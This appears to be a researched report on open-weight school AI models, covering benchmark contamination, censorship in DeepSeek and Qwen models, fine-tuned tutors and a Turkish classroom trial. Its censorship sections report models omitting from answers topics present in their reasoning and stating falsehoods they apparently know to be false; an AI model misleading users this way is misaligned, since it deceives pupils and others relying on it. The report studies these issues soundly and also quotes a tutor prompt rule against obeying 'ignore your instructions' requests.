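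Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must draw on something already in the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues think it was memorised answers, and they trace the effect to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect. Over many random updates, this imbalance pushes the probability up. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. The tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so random training strengthens them.

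To test this explanation, the team wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined it.

This supports the contamination account but doesn't settle it. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, and the team gave partial credit for close answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. Random rewards may bring out Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, or strong models may benefit from such rewards regardless of family. According to the review, the cause is still open, but there is agreement that a benchmark older than the model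 can make any reward look useful.

Outsiders found a separate flaw in DeepSeek's published method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and showed that GRPO can make wrong answers progressively longer. GRPO divides each answer's score by its length. If a 1,000-token answer and a 5,000-token answer are both wrong and both score −1, each token of the longer answer receives a fifth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. A model trained this way can learn to ramble when it gets a problem wrong, which is a flaw in a tutor because long working looks careful. Wu and colleagues at Youdao, who knew of this finding, describe the bias in their paper and removed the division from their own training.

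### What this means for Confucius3-Math's scores

The completion rates above come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so applying them to Confucius3-Math, which was built from a 14-billion-weight model, is an inference. Confucius3-Math descends from the general Qwen2.5, not the mathematics version, so the 21% rate for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is a better guide than the mathematics version's 55%. Later training may also have weakened or strengthened whatever the base model had memorised.

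Youdao's data cleaning could not remove questions already stored in Qwen2.5's weights, so Confucius3-Math's 98% on MATH-500 and its smaller gain there over the base model are both suspect. AIME 2025 is much better evidence because its questions could have leaked only through Youdao's own data. The contest took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek had released the distilled model. Confucius3-Math solved about 21 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved about 13.

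A model can therefore be built on a contaminated base model and still be good at mathematics, but a school can't use the model's score on an old benchmark to predict how well it will handle a worksheet a teacher has just written.

The benchmarks closest to Chinese schoolwork may have been in Qwen2.5's training data. GAOKAO-Bench and CMATH date from 2023 and MathBench from 2024, so all three are at least as old as Qwen2.5, and none is among the six benchmarks that Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested. Because Confucius3-Math's weights are public, anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the completion test on these three.

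Evaluators can also avoid contamination by keeping benchmarks private, as CAISI did with some of those it used in its May 2026 evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Contamination may not explain the difference, since DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. In mathematics, however, V4 Pro came close to the best American models, scoring 96% or 97% on each of CAISI's three tests.

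### Censorship in DeepSeek's models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to politics. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. On one dataset, V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

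CAISI is not a neutral party. Its announcement describes the exercise as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". So it matters that university researchers found the same tendency with different methods.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered censored protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

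The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't be the whole explanation. Pan and Xu suspect regulation. Since 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and many AI services offered to the public must pass a security assessment before launch. They stress that their comparison does not prove the rules caused the censorship.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the topic's keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. This happened with none of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. Counting keywords is crude because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but it detects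 omissions that counting refusals would miss.

These omissions were most common for legal institutions, politics and history. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, while none of the technology or environment topics did. A model could therefore pass all of a school's mathematics and science tests and still be unsuitable for teaching history.

Pupils can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they are unlikely to notice a fact missing from a fluent answer. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A pupil might copy either answer into a civics essay.

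All of these audits used questions about China. They are good evidence that Chinese models distort Chinese politics, but a civics teacher can't use them to judge how fairly an American model covers American politics.

### Missing or suppressed

Jasser's single trial with the protest app could not show whether the model had never seen the missing events or had learned to withhold them. Open weights have helped researchers answer this for some models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. The weights must therefore still have contained the facts, and later training had made the models unlikely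 to state them.

The researchers chose questions on which Qwen3-32B had done badly, so their results don't show how often it misleads people in ordinary use. Several techniques, including fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, made answers more truthful, but none removed every falsehood. When asked to judge their own answers, the censored models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. A supplier to schools might be able to use this kind of self-check to catch false answers before they reach pupils.

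### What the distilled models inherited

Naseh and colleagues tested the exact model on which Youdao built Confucius3-Math. They first collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, excluding any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. R1 answered 97% of these with a stock passage favourable to China and refused the rest. It did the same when people ran it on their own machines, so the censorship came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

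On the same prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B refused or gave a stock answer only 0.29% of the time, or about 29 times in 10,030. Most of R1's overt censorship did not carry over to the model that Youdao used.

That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers counted refusals and stock passages, so they would have missed a fluent answer that misled by omission. They also prompted the distilled models only in English, while pupils use Confucius3-Math in Chinese. The Qwen base could also have added its own slant, although the evidence for this comes from Qwen3, a later generation.

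Naseh and colleagues measured censorship of only 0.15% in DeepSeek's distilled model built on Llama, with 70 billion weights. This seems to conflict with *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, in which Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the same model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other topics sensitive to the party. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Rager and colleagues searched for topics the model refuses and then wrote new requests about them, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often it censored its answers to a fixed list. A model can refuse some requests on many topics and still answer nearly everything on a given list.

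Distillation can transmit censorship. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor some other Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. So the low rate in Youdao's base model probably reflects what DeepSeek happened to include in the 800,000 examples. A different selection could have given a very different result, which mathematics benchmarks would not have revealed.

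A 2026 experiment is consistent with the low rate. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the censorship did not carry over. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of them, while CTGT's model described evidence of internment. CTGT tested only one pair of models and can't explain why the censorship disappeared.

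### Retraining R1 to remove the censorship

Because R1's weights were published, the US search company Perplexity could retrain the model on topics it censored. Perplexity identified about 300 such topics, assembled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and released the retrained model as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on R1-1776 and found no refusals or stock passages.

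R1-1776's answers were not always accurate. The researchers also got R1 itself to answer most of the censored questions, then asked GPT-4.1 which model's answers were more factual. It chose R1's in 58% of cases and R1-1776's in 42%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. A history teacher who switched to the retrained model to avoid refusals could get errors like this, which are harder to notice than a refusal.

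Quantization could also bring the censorship back. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776 at full precision and after quantization to 8 bits per weight. The quantized model refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full-precision model discussed freely. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version during development but was serving the quantized one to customers. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

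Schools are especially likely to run quantized models because their hardware is limited, and a test of the original Confucius3-Math does not cover its quantized versions.

### Newer Chinese models

Political censorship persists in newer models, though its extent depends on the language and on who runs the model. In December 2025, CAISI found that the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with those from September because CAISI had since enlarged its question set. An audit in English alone would have missed most of this agreement, which matters for a model made for Chinese pupils.

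*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with harmless political requests and with requests based on criticism of China found in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical requests. Ten of the 19 models tested had drops of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests.

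Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped by 64 points, but Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could respond. If the benchmark counts each block as a refusal, the blocking explains at most 27.5 of the 64 points, and the rest probably comes from the model. A school that ran the downloaded weights would avoid the blocking but would still get any behavior that comes from the weights.

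CAISI separates the two in the same way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on their own servers, because tests through a developer's service may give different results. But a government auditor can choose to measure censorship in one model and not in the next, and neither this assessment nor CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has a section on political content.

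### How much openness contributed

Outsiders found faults in these models within months of R1's release. Open weights made the faults easier to find, and some could not have been found without them.

| Finding | What the researchers needed | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek refuses 36% of political questions in Chinese | Answers | Yes |
| R1's answers omit topics present in its chain of thought | Answers and the full chain of thought | Only if the provider shows it |
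| Qwen2.5 completes benchmark questions | Continuations of plain text | Only if the service allows them |
| Random rewards raise Qwen's score | Weights that they could retrain | Not through an ordinary service |
| R1's censorship is in the model itself | A copy to run independently | No |
| Quantization restores refusals | The same model at two precisions | Only if the provider offers both |

Pan and Xu included closed models in their study, so researchers can find political censorship without published weights. The weights are more useful for finding the cause of a fault. They also let others attempt a repair, as Perplexity did by retraining R1, which it could not have done if the model were closed.

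The evidence therefore supports Youdao's claim that people can scrutinise an open model. Youdao also hopes that this scrutiny will ensure the proper development of education, but that requires somebody to act on the findings. Youdao changed its training after reading about the length bias, and Perplexity corrected the version it served. Both companies chose to make these fixes and had their own reasons to care about the problem.

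Under a permissive licence, Alibaba does not have to withdraw a benchmark score that contamination may have inflated, and DeepSeek does not have to tell people who downloaded R1 about its censorship. Neither company is likely to know every school and supplier using models derived from its own. DeepSeek also has a strong reason to keep the censorship, because a Chinese developer that removed it could break the rules Pan and Xu describe.

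Youdao released Confucius3-Math in June 2025, before Wu, Zhang and colleagues published their contamination results in July. Any school that had already downloaded the model would have had to come across the paper, recognise that its tutor was derived from Qwen2.5, and work out whether the results applied.

Researchers also pay far less attention to a school model with a few downloads a month than to R1 and Qwen2.5, which many teams have examined because millions of people use them or build on them. And a school can't determine how its tutor behaves from an audit of the base model. Censorship of the test prompts, for example, fell from near-total in R1 to 0.29% in Youdao's base.

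## OmniEdu: building a teaching model from shared models and data

Youdao's argument for openness is that outsiders will scrutinise an open model and contribute to it. The audits of Qwen2.5 and R1 are evidence about scrutiny. OmniEdu, a family of three school models from September 2026, is a better test of contribution because its makers built it almost entirely from work that others had published.

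Liang and colleagues at Peking University, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhongguancun Academy built OmniEdu by fine-tuning three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 69,999 examples. They published the weights, code and examples, so outsiders can read the fine-tuning data, which they can't do with Confucius3-Math. OmniEdu is still not fully open, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed its own training data. The team fine-tuned the models with a "nothink" format, which has no separate chain of thought, so any working appears in the reply that the pupil reads.

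### One mistake, four replies

According to Liang and colleagues, earlier education models are usually good at solving problems or at tutoring, but seldom at both. They blame the training data, which developers usually mix by source or subject without considering what each example trains the model to do. Their own training examples fall under four capabilities.

Suppose a pupil writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 "because 35 is bigger than 4". Here is how a model might respond under each heading, with the number of training examples OmniEdu has for that heading.

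| Capability | Examples | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Subject competence | 31,855 | 0.4 is bigger. It equals 0.40, or 40 hundredths, and 0.35 is only 35 hundredths. |
| Curriculum grounding | 9,381 | This question is about comparing decimals, usually taught at around nine or ten. The pupil needs to understand place value first. |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 5,489 | The pupil is reading the digits after the point as a whole number, and may not know that the first place means tenths. |
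| Pedagogical action and scaffolding | 14,226 | How could you write 0.4 with two digits after the point? |

The replies about curriculum and diagnosis would mostly help a teacher, or software that picks the next exercise. The other 9,048 examples are general instructions, which the team included to help the models keep their ordinary abilities.

A model trained on both solutions and hints could learn conflicting behaviours, because a good hint withholds the answer that a good solution gives. The team therefore attached one of 20 standing instructions to each example, describing the behaviour it wanted, such as Socratic questioning or a fully reasoned solution. A supplier can then choose the behaviour by choosing the instruction. A pupil who runs the model at home can do the same, and may well prefer the instruction to give answers.

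### From 1.34 million examples to 60,951

The team began with about 1.34 million educational examples from more than 100 sources and kept roughly one in 22.

| Step | What made the decision | Examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Fixed rules | 870,711 |
| Audit and repair | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B | 440,100 |
| Thinning the largest sources, then scoring | A similarity measure, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra | 121,318 |
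| Selection for variety | The same similarity measure | 60,951 |

The cleaning rules removed duplicates, incomplete records, off-topic material and data with unclear terms of use. The team used programs to verify answers where possible. It also removed examples that overlapped with the tests it planned to use.

Qwen3.5-122B then scored each remaining example from 0 to 100. The team kept examples that scored 85 or more and discarded those below 50. For the rest, it had the faulty response to the question rewritten and kept the new version only if it passed a second audit. The criteria varied by capability. For example, a diagnosis had to be based on something in the pupil's work, and a tutoring reply lost marks for giving away the answer too early.

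Some sources were far too large for the mixture. RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, still had 60,180 examples, so the team cut it to 5,000. They used an embedding model to map each example to a point, with similar texts close together, then repeatedly picked the example farthest from those already chosen. This gives more variety than a random sample.

GPT-5.6-Terra scored the remaining examples from 1 to 5 on several criteria, such as completeness, relevance and clarity. An example needed at least 3 on every criterion that applied, and at least 4 on critical ones such as correctness. In the final selection, the team limited each type of task by number of tokens instead of number of examples, since a long tutoring dialogue can contain ten times as much text as a hint.

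Liang and colleagues do not mention any stage where teachers read the examples. In practice, then, "good teaching" in this dataset means whatever two language models rated highly. One comes from the same family as the models being trained, so an error common to Qwen models could pass its audit. The other is closed, so anyone who wants to repeat that step depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it.

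It is also unclear how much the filtering helped. The team credits its careful selection for the results but doesn't compare its model with one trained on, say, 60,951 random examples from the original pool. Since the finished dataset is public, other researchers could at least test whether the balance between the four capabilities matters.

### What other people supplied

OmniEdu's three starting models and its auditor came from Alibaba. The largest source of subject questions was GSM8K, OpenAI's public collection of school word problems, with 4,534 examples. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, supplied 4,391, and CMM-Math, a Chinese mathematics collection, supplied 3,182. Tutoring material came from projects such as OATutor and SocraTeach. The training software, LLaMA-Factory, also came from outside the project.

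The responses in the training set total about 16 million tokens, and the models went through them three times. Pretraining Instella, a much smaller model, took more than 4 trillion tokens. A university group can afford to train a model on 16 million tokens, and it can start immediately without negotiating with Alibaba or OpenAI.

There are other projects like OmniEdu. eth-nlped built *TutorRL-7B-think*, a research model, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated classroom conversations, with no human-labelled data. AlphaGalileo's *An Open-Source Large Language Model for Chinese Education Research* describes CELLM, a 1.5-billion-weight model whose developers published the data and code for others to build on.

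OmniEdu is good evidence that open releases get reused across companies and universities. It is weaker evidence for Youdao's claim that people from different sectors would take part. All of OmniEdu's authors belong to research institutions, and the paper describes no role for schools, teachers or parents. Alibaba and OpenAI did not have to do anything after publishing their files, so "reuse" describes the relationship better than "collaboration".

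Reuse is also limited to what has been published. Liang and colleagues could download Confucius3-Math and compare it with their own models, but they did not have access to Youdao's 330,000 corrected school problems, which would have suited their dataset well.

### Results against untuned and closed models

Liang and colleagues ran nine educational benchmarks. The table compares OmniEdu-27B with the Qwen model it came from and with the best of three closed models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has its own column because its weights are public, although the paper lists it as proprietary too. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which use the benchmark's own scale.

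| Benchmark | Untuned Qwen, 27B | OmniEdu-27B | Best closed model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K12-Bench (relations between topics) | 52.1 | **63.1** | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| MathFish (matching problems to standards) | 83.5 | **85.9** | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| EDUMATH (writing problems to fit a standard) | 70.6 | 87.0 | 84.9 | **90.0** |
| GAOKAO-Bench (university entrance exam) | 91.6 | 94.9 | **97.2** | 94.9 |
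| EXAMS-V (exams in several languages, some with images) | 68.7 | 69.5 | 64.3 | **87.3** |
| MDK12-Bench (school exams in several subjects) | 46.0 | 57.8 | 57.5 | **63.6** |
| MathTutorBench (scaffolding, share of comparisons won) | 57.2 | 78.7 | **87.9** | 20.0 |
| TutorBench (explanations, feedback and hints) | 58.6 | 59.4 | 54.0 | **63.7** |
| LongTutor (using a pupil's history) | 36.8 | 66.3 | **84.2** | 74.7 |
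| LongTutor (quality of teaching) | 2.74 | **3.02** | 2.72 | 2.17 |

OmniEdu-27B's LongTutor score of 66.3 is a correction of the 78.2 printed in the paper. Its three component scores average 66.3, and the printed score for each of the other 15 models is the simple average of its components. Unless one of the components is a misprint, OmniEdu-27B is no better than the 9-billion-weight version at using a pupil's history, and worse than all the closed models.

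OmniEdu-27B improved on its starting model in every row and beat the best closed model in seven of the ten, a strong result for a model of its size. However, some losses are not visible in the totals, and a few of them matter for teaching.

On TutorBench, the 27-billion-weight model's score for text explanations fell from 69.7% to 65.7%, while its score for hints rose from 54.7% to 61.4%. The two smaller models also got worse at text explanations. The fine-tuning seems to have made all three models prompt pupils more and explain less, which suits a pupil who almost understands the lesson better than one who never understood it.

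The MathFish results show a similar trade-off. OmniEdu-27B recognised 68% of the true matches between a problem and a curriculum standard, up from 46%, but it also accepted more false ones. When the standard was closely related to the right one, it correctly rejected 79% of false matches, down from 88%. A teacher who used it to find practice problems would get more of the right ones, but also more that don't quite fit the standard.

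Diagnosis remained hard for every model. OmniEdu-27B had the highest accuracy at judging what a pupil knows, but it was right only 54% of the time. Its F1 score, which penalises a model for overusing some categories and missing others, fell from 38.4% to 30.6%.

The smaller models' gains probably overstate how much their tutoring improved, because part of what they learned from fine-tuning was simply to answer the question. The 9-billion-weight model went from 14% to 75% on MathTutorBench, but it and the 4-billion-weight model started from Qwen versions labelled "Base", Alibaba's name for models with little or no training in following instructions. On LongTutor's questions about pupils' histories, the untuned 9-billion-weight model scored 6% and the untuned 4-billion-weight model 26%. A larger model in the same family is unlikely to be that much less able, so it may have been failing to answer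 in the required form.

Familiarity with the tests may also have helped. The training sources include sets named MathFish, TutorBench-v6, MathTutor-v6 and LongTutor-Gold. The team says it removed overlapping examples, so the models probably did not train on the test questions, but they did train on very similar exercises. K12-Bench is the team's own benchmark. On the school exams, which are more independent evidence, the 27-billion-weight model gained 3.3 points on GAOKAO-Bench, 0.9 on EXAMS-V and 11.7 on MDK12-Bench.

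OmniEdu-27B also scored about 98% on GAOKAO-Bench's politics and history questions. Because the benchmark grades answers against a Chinese exam's answer key, these scores would not expose the political omissions that researchers found in Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 models, and the paper contains no other test that would.

Some of the comparisons with other models are hard to believe. Confucius3-Math scored 0% on MathFish, a yes-or-no test on which guessing should score about 50%. On EXAMS-V, four school models from three different developers all scored 21.95%, with identical results in every subject and language the paper lists. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 25% on the same test but 96% on GAOKAO-Bench. Most likely, the scoring program could not read many of these models' answers. If so, OmniEdu's lead over them on those tests is partly due to how it formats its answers.

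All nine benchmarks score the model's replies. Liang and colleagues did not measure what pupils learned from using OmniEdu, and a hint that scores well on a benchmark may not help a pupil in practice.

### Higher scores on teachers' exams

Five months earlier, *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a more striking result with an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On 920 multiple-choice questions from teachers' exams, the untuned model got 83.37% right. Reinforcement learning raised this to 94.13%, fine-tuning on the model's own best answers to 96.20%, and a second round of reinforcement learning to 96.52%. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 90.55%.

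The choice of training questions casts doubt on the result. To find hard questions, the team had Qwen3-32B attempt "all questions in the pedagogy dataset" 30 times and discarded those it always got right, which left 440 for training. The paper does not describe a separate set of training questions, and if "the pedagogy dataset" means the benchmark, the model trained on nearly half of its own test questions. The improvement is about 121 more correct answers out of 920, and memorisation could account for all of them.

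Even a clean result on a teachers' exam would not have shown that the model can teach. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with free conversation and real learners. They also tested a related Qwen model on TutorBench, where fine-tuning raised its score from 55.4% to 61.6%. However, their judge was a newer version of Claude than the one the official leaderboard uses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.5% in their test and 53.7% on the leaderboard, so the change of judge may have raised scores by almost five points. Their 61.6% therefore can't safely be compared with OmniEdu-27B's 59.4%.

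### Small models and school science

The smaller open-weight models may already be good enough for plain subject knowledge. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, published in September 2026, tests nine of them on 2,228 questions that follow the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools use. Seven scored above 90% on both the middle-school and high-school questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, scored 94% on the middle-school questions and 96% on the high-school ones. Larger models did not always score higher, since Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, scored 93% on both.

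The researchers also relied mostly on AI models to make this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers, and three other models checked them. One of the checkers, Nemotron 3 Super, also marked the responses. Another, gpt-oss-120b, got the top score of 98%. The researchers had dropped any question on which the checkers disagreed, so the test left out questions that gpt-oss-120b might have disputed.

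A former science teacher on the research team reviewed 240 of the questions and found no wrong answers. Four questions did not fit their standard. One, for example, asked for the unit of frequency when the standard was about how a wave's amplitude relates to its energy. None of the 240 used a diagram or required interpreting data. The researchers ask whether the test is too easy, and every question in one group on engineering design was trivial for the models. A high score is useful evidence that a model can state school science correctly in words, but the test leaves out much of what happens in a science lesson.

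### School tutors without an evaluation

The shared models and data that let a university team build OmniEdu also let anyone build a bad tutor. A developer can upload a model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and call it a tutor for schools without an editor or examiner seeing it first. This is the quality-control objection to open weights, and examples are easy to find.

BritxAI's *Astro-edu 1.0* is a mathematics tutor for British pupils aged 11 to 16. It uses the unchanged weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with an added instruction and some settings. BritxAI discloses this, and in the model card it warns against unsupervised use by children and explains that the model has no safety filter for them. But the card contains no evaluation, so a school can't tell whether the added instruction helps. It also has a template placeholder instead of an address for reporting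 safeguarding concerns.

*MzansiLM-Tutor*, by a developer with the username misterseitz, is a tutor for South African pupils in grades 1 to 12, in 11 languages. It has 125 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Confucius3-Math. The developer warns on the model card that the model may invent things, but also writes that it "excels at" explaining the curriculum. The only supporting figure is a final training loss of 2.101, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 12%. This measures how well the model fits its training text, so a parent can't use it to judge whether the model's explanation of photosynthesis in isiZulu is true. The card shows 228 downloads in a month, compared with 17 for Confucius3-Math.

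Other model cards report even less. RayLLLLL's *magpie-math-tutor* lists its training data as "an unknown dataset". SBDO1's *SBD03* describes an educational tutor trained on 72 question-and-answer pairs and reports only the loss. Baloch's *Math Tutor* mentions an evaluation on GSM8K but gives no score.

Some small developers do better. *smart-tutor-adtc-2026*, by edwardafd, is an offline tutor for African schools that runs on an ordinary laptop. The developer wrote 30 test questions and kept them out of the training data. The original Qwen model answered all 30 correctly, and the adapted one answered 29. The developer reports this drop in the model card, describes the remaining fault and explains that the fine-tuning was meant to make the model end each solution with a clearly marked answer that a blind pupil's screen reader can find. Thirty questions are too few to establish much, since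 one error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%, but a school at least learns what the developer tried and what went wrong.

QuantumLearningMachines' *QLM Socratic Math Tutor* comes with a larger evaluation, in which keyword rules scored 200 replies. Its model card also shows why reported figures need checking. The results table lists 74.5% of replies as relevant to the pupil's specific error, but according to the limitations section, only 28% target the error and 68% ask a generic question.

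These seven cards are examples, not a survey. Five give no score for either correct answers or good tutoring. Most look like experiments or student projects, and there is no sign that a school relies on any of them.

Closed models don't prevent this problem either. BritxAI changed only the instruction and settings. A company could do much the same with a closed model through its developer's service, then sell the result to schools without publishing a model card. The developer could cut that company off if it learned of a problem, whereas Alibaba can't cut off BritxAI. But a school can find out in two minutes what is inside Astro-edu.

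### Testing by a third party

Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders can at least test these models without permission. For OmniEdu's evaluation, for example, Liang and colleagues downloaded and tested five school models from other developers.

They also tested closed models through the providers' services. Published weights let researchers compare an adapted model with the exact model it came from. Without that comparison, nobody would know that OmniEdu's explanations had got worse or that the African tutor had answered one fewer question correctly than its original model. When a company adapts a closed model, outsiders usually can't tell which model it started from, let alone run the two side by side.

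Testing Singh and colleagues' method on two public question sets would be a good way to find out whether its gains extend beyond the original 920 questions. One is the science benchmark, whose code is also public. The other is *EDU 1.0*, from the three-country project on teachers' exams. Candidates select an answer in 8,868 of its 10,013 questions, so a program can mark those. The developer of the offline African tutor has also published the tutor's checksum.

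The tester needs some skill. Confucius3-Math is a competent mathematics model that scored 0% because of how it formats yes-or-no answers, and a tester who took that score at face value would reject it. The tester also needs a reason to test the model. Astro-edu's card shows one download in a month, which may have come from the company itself.

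## A Turkish school trial and the safety of adapted tutors

To find out whether pupils learn from a tutor such as OmniEdu, researchers must let them use it and then set an exam without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PNAS published the study in 2025.

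### Three groups and an exam without AI

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part, and the main sample has 839 pupils. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and pupils practised on their own. They then sat a closed-book exam whose problems closely matched the practice problems. Graders from outside the school marked both the practice and the exam, which counted towards pupils' grades.

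The three groups differed only in the practice period. Some classes worked with their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, the same window with more careful instructions for the model. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The school had already put pupils into ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups.

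The scores below are out of 100. For the two AI groups, each score is the textbook group's average plus the tutor's estimated effect.

| Group | Pupils | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 242 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the harm is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and the pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had used only the textbook. It avoided the harm, but there is no sign that it taught them more than the textbook alone did.

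The pupils misjudged how much both tutors helped them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A school choosing a tutor would therefore learn very little from asking pupils how much it helped.

### Hints instead of answers

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both sets of instructions. GPT Base's instructions contained the problem, such as finding the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and told the model to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer therefore usually got it.

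GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the pupil's working first, to give as little help as possible at the start, and never to give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and the mistakes they expected. For this problem, they warned that some pupils would give the slope as 2 instead of 2/3 because they had not rearranged the equation first. If a pupil had made no progress, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

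GPT Tutor had two advantages, correct solutions and a rule against giving them to students, and the trial did not test them separately. The solutions were useful, since GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times.

Still, Bastani and colleagues think copying did more damage than wrong answers. GPT Base's reasoning errors lowered practice scores, but pupils did no worse on the exam problems that matched those errors. If they had been studying the faulty solutions, some of the confusion should have carried over. The message logs also support this explanation, since pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. However, there is weak evidence that arithmetic errors did carry over to the exam.

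If copying is the main problem, a more accurate model won't solve it. Confucius3-Math got 96% of Youdao's everyday school problems right. A pupil who copied from it would hand in much better homework than one who copied from GPT Base, but might learn just as little.

### Protection outside the weights

GPT Base and GPT Tutor had identical weights. The protections for pupils were all in the instructions and the teachers' notes, which belong to the deployment layer. The trial used a closed model from 2023 and did not test open release, but it is relevant because downloaded weights come without this layer. A vendor can leave it out to save work, and a pupil who runs the model at home can delete it.

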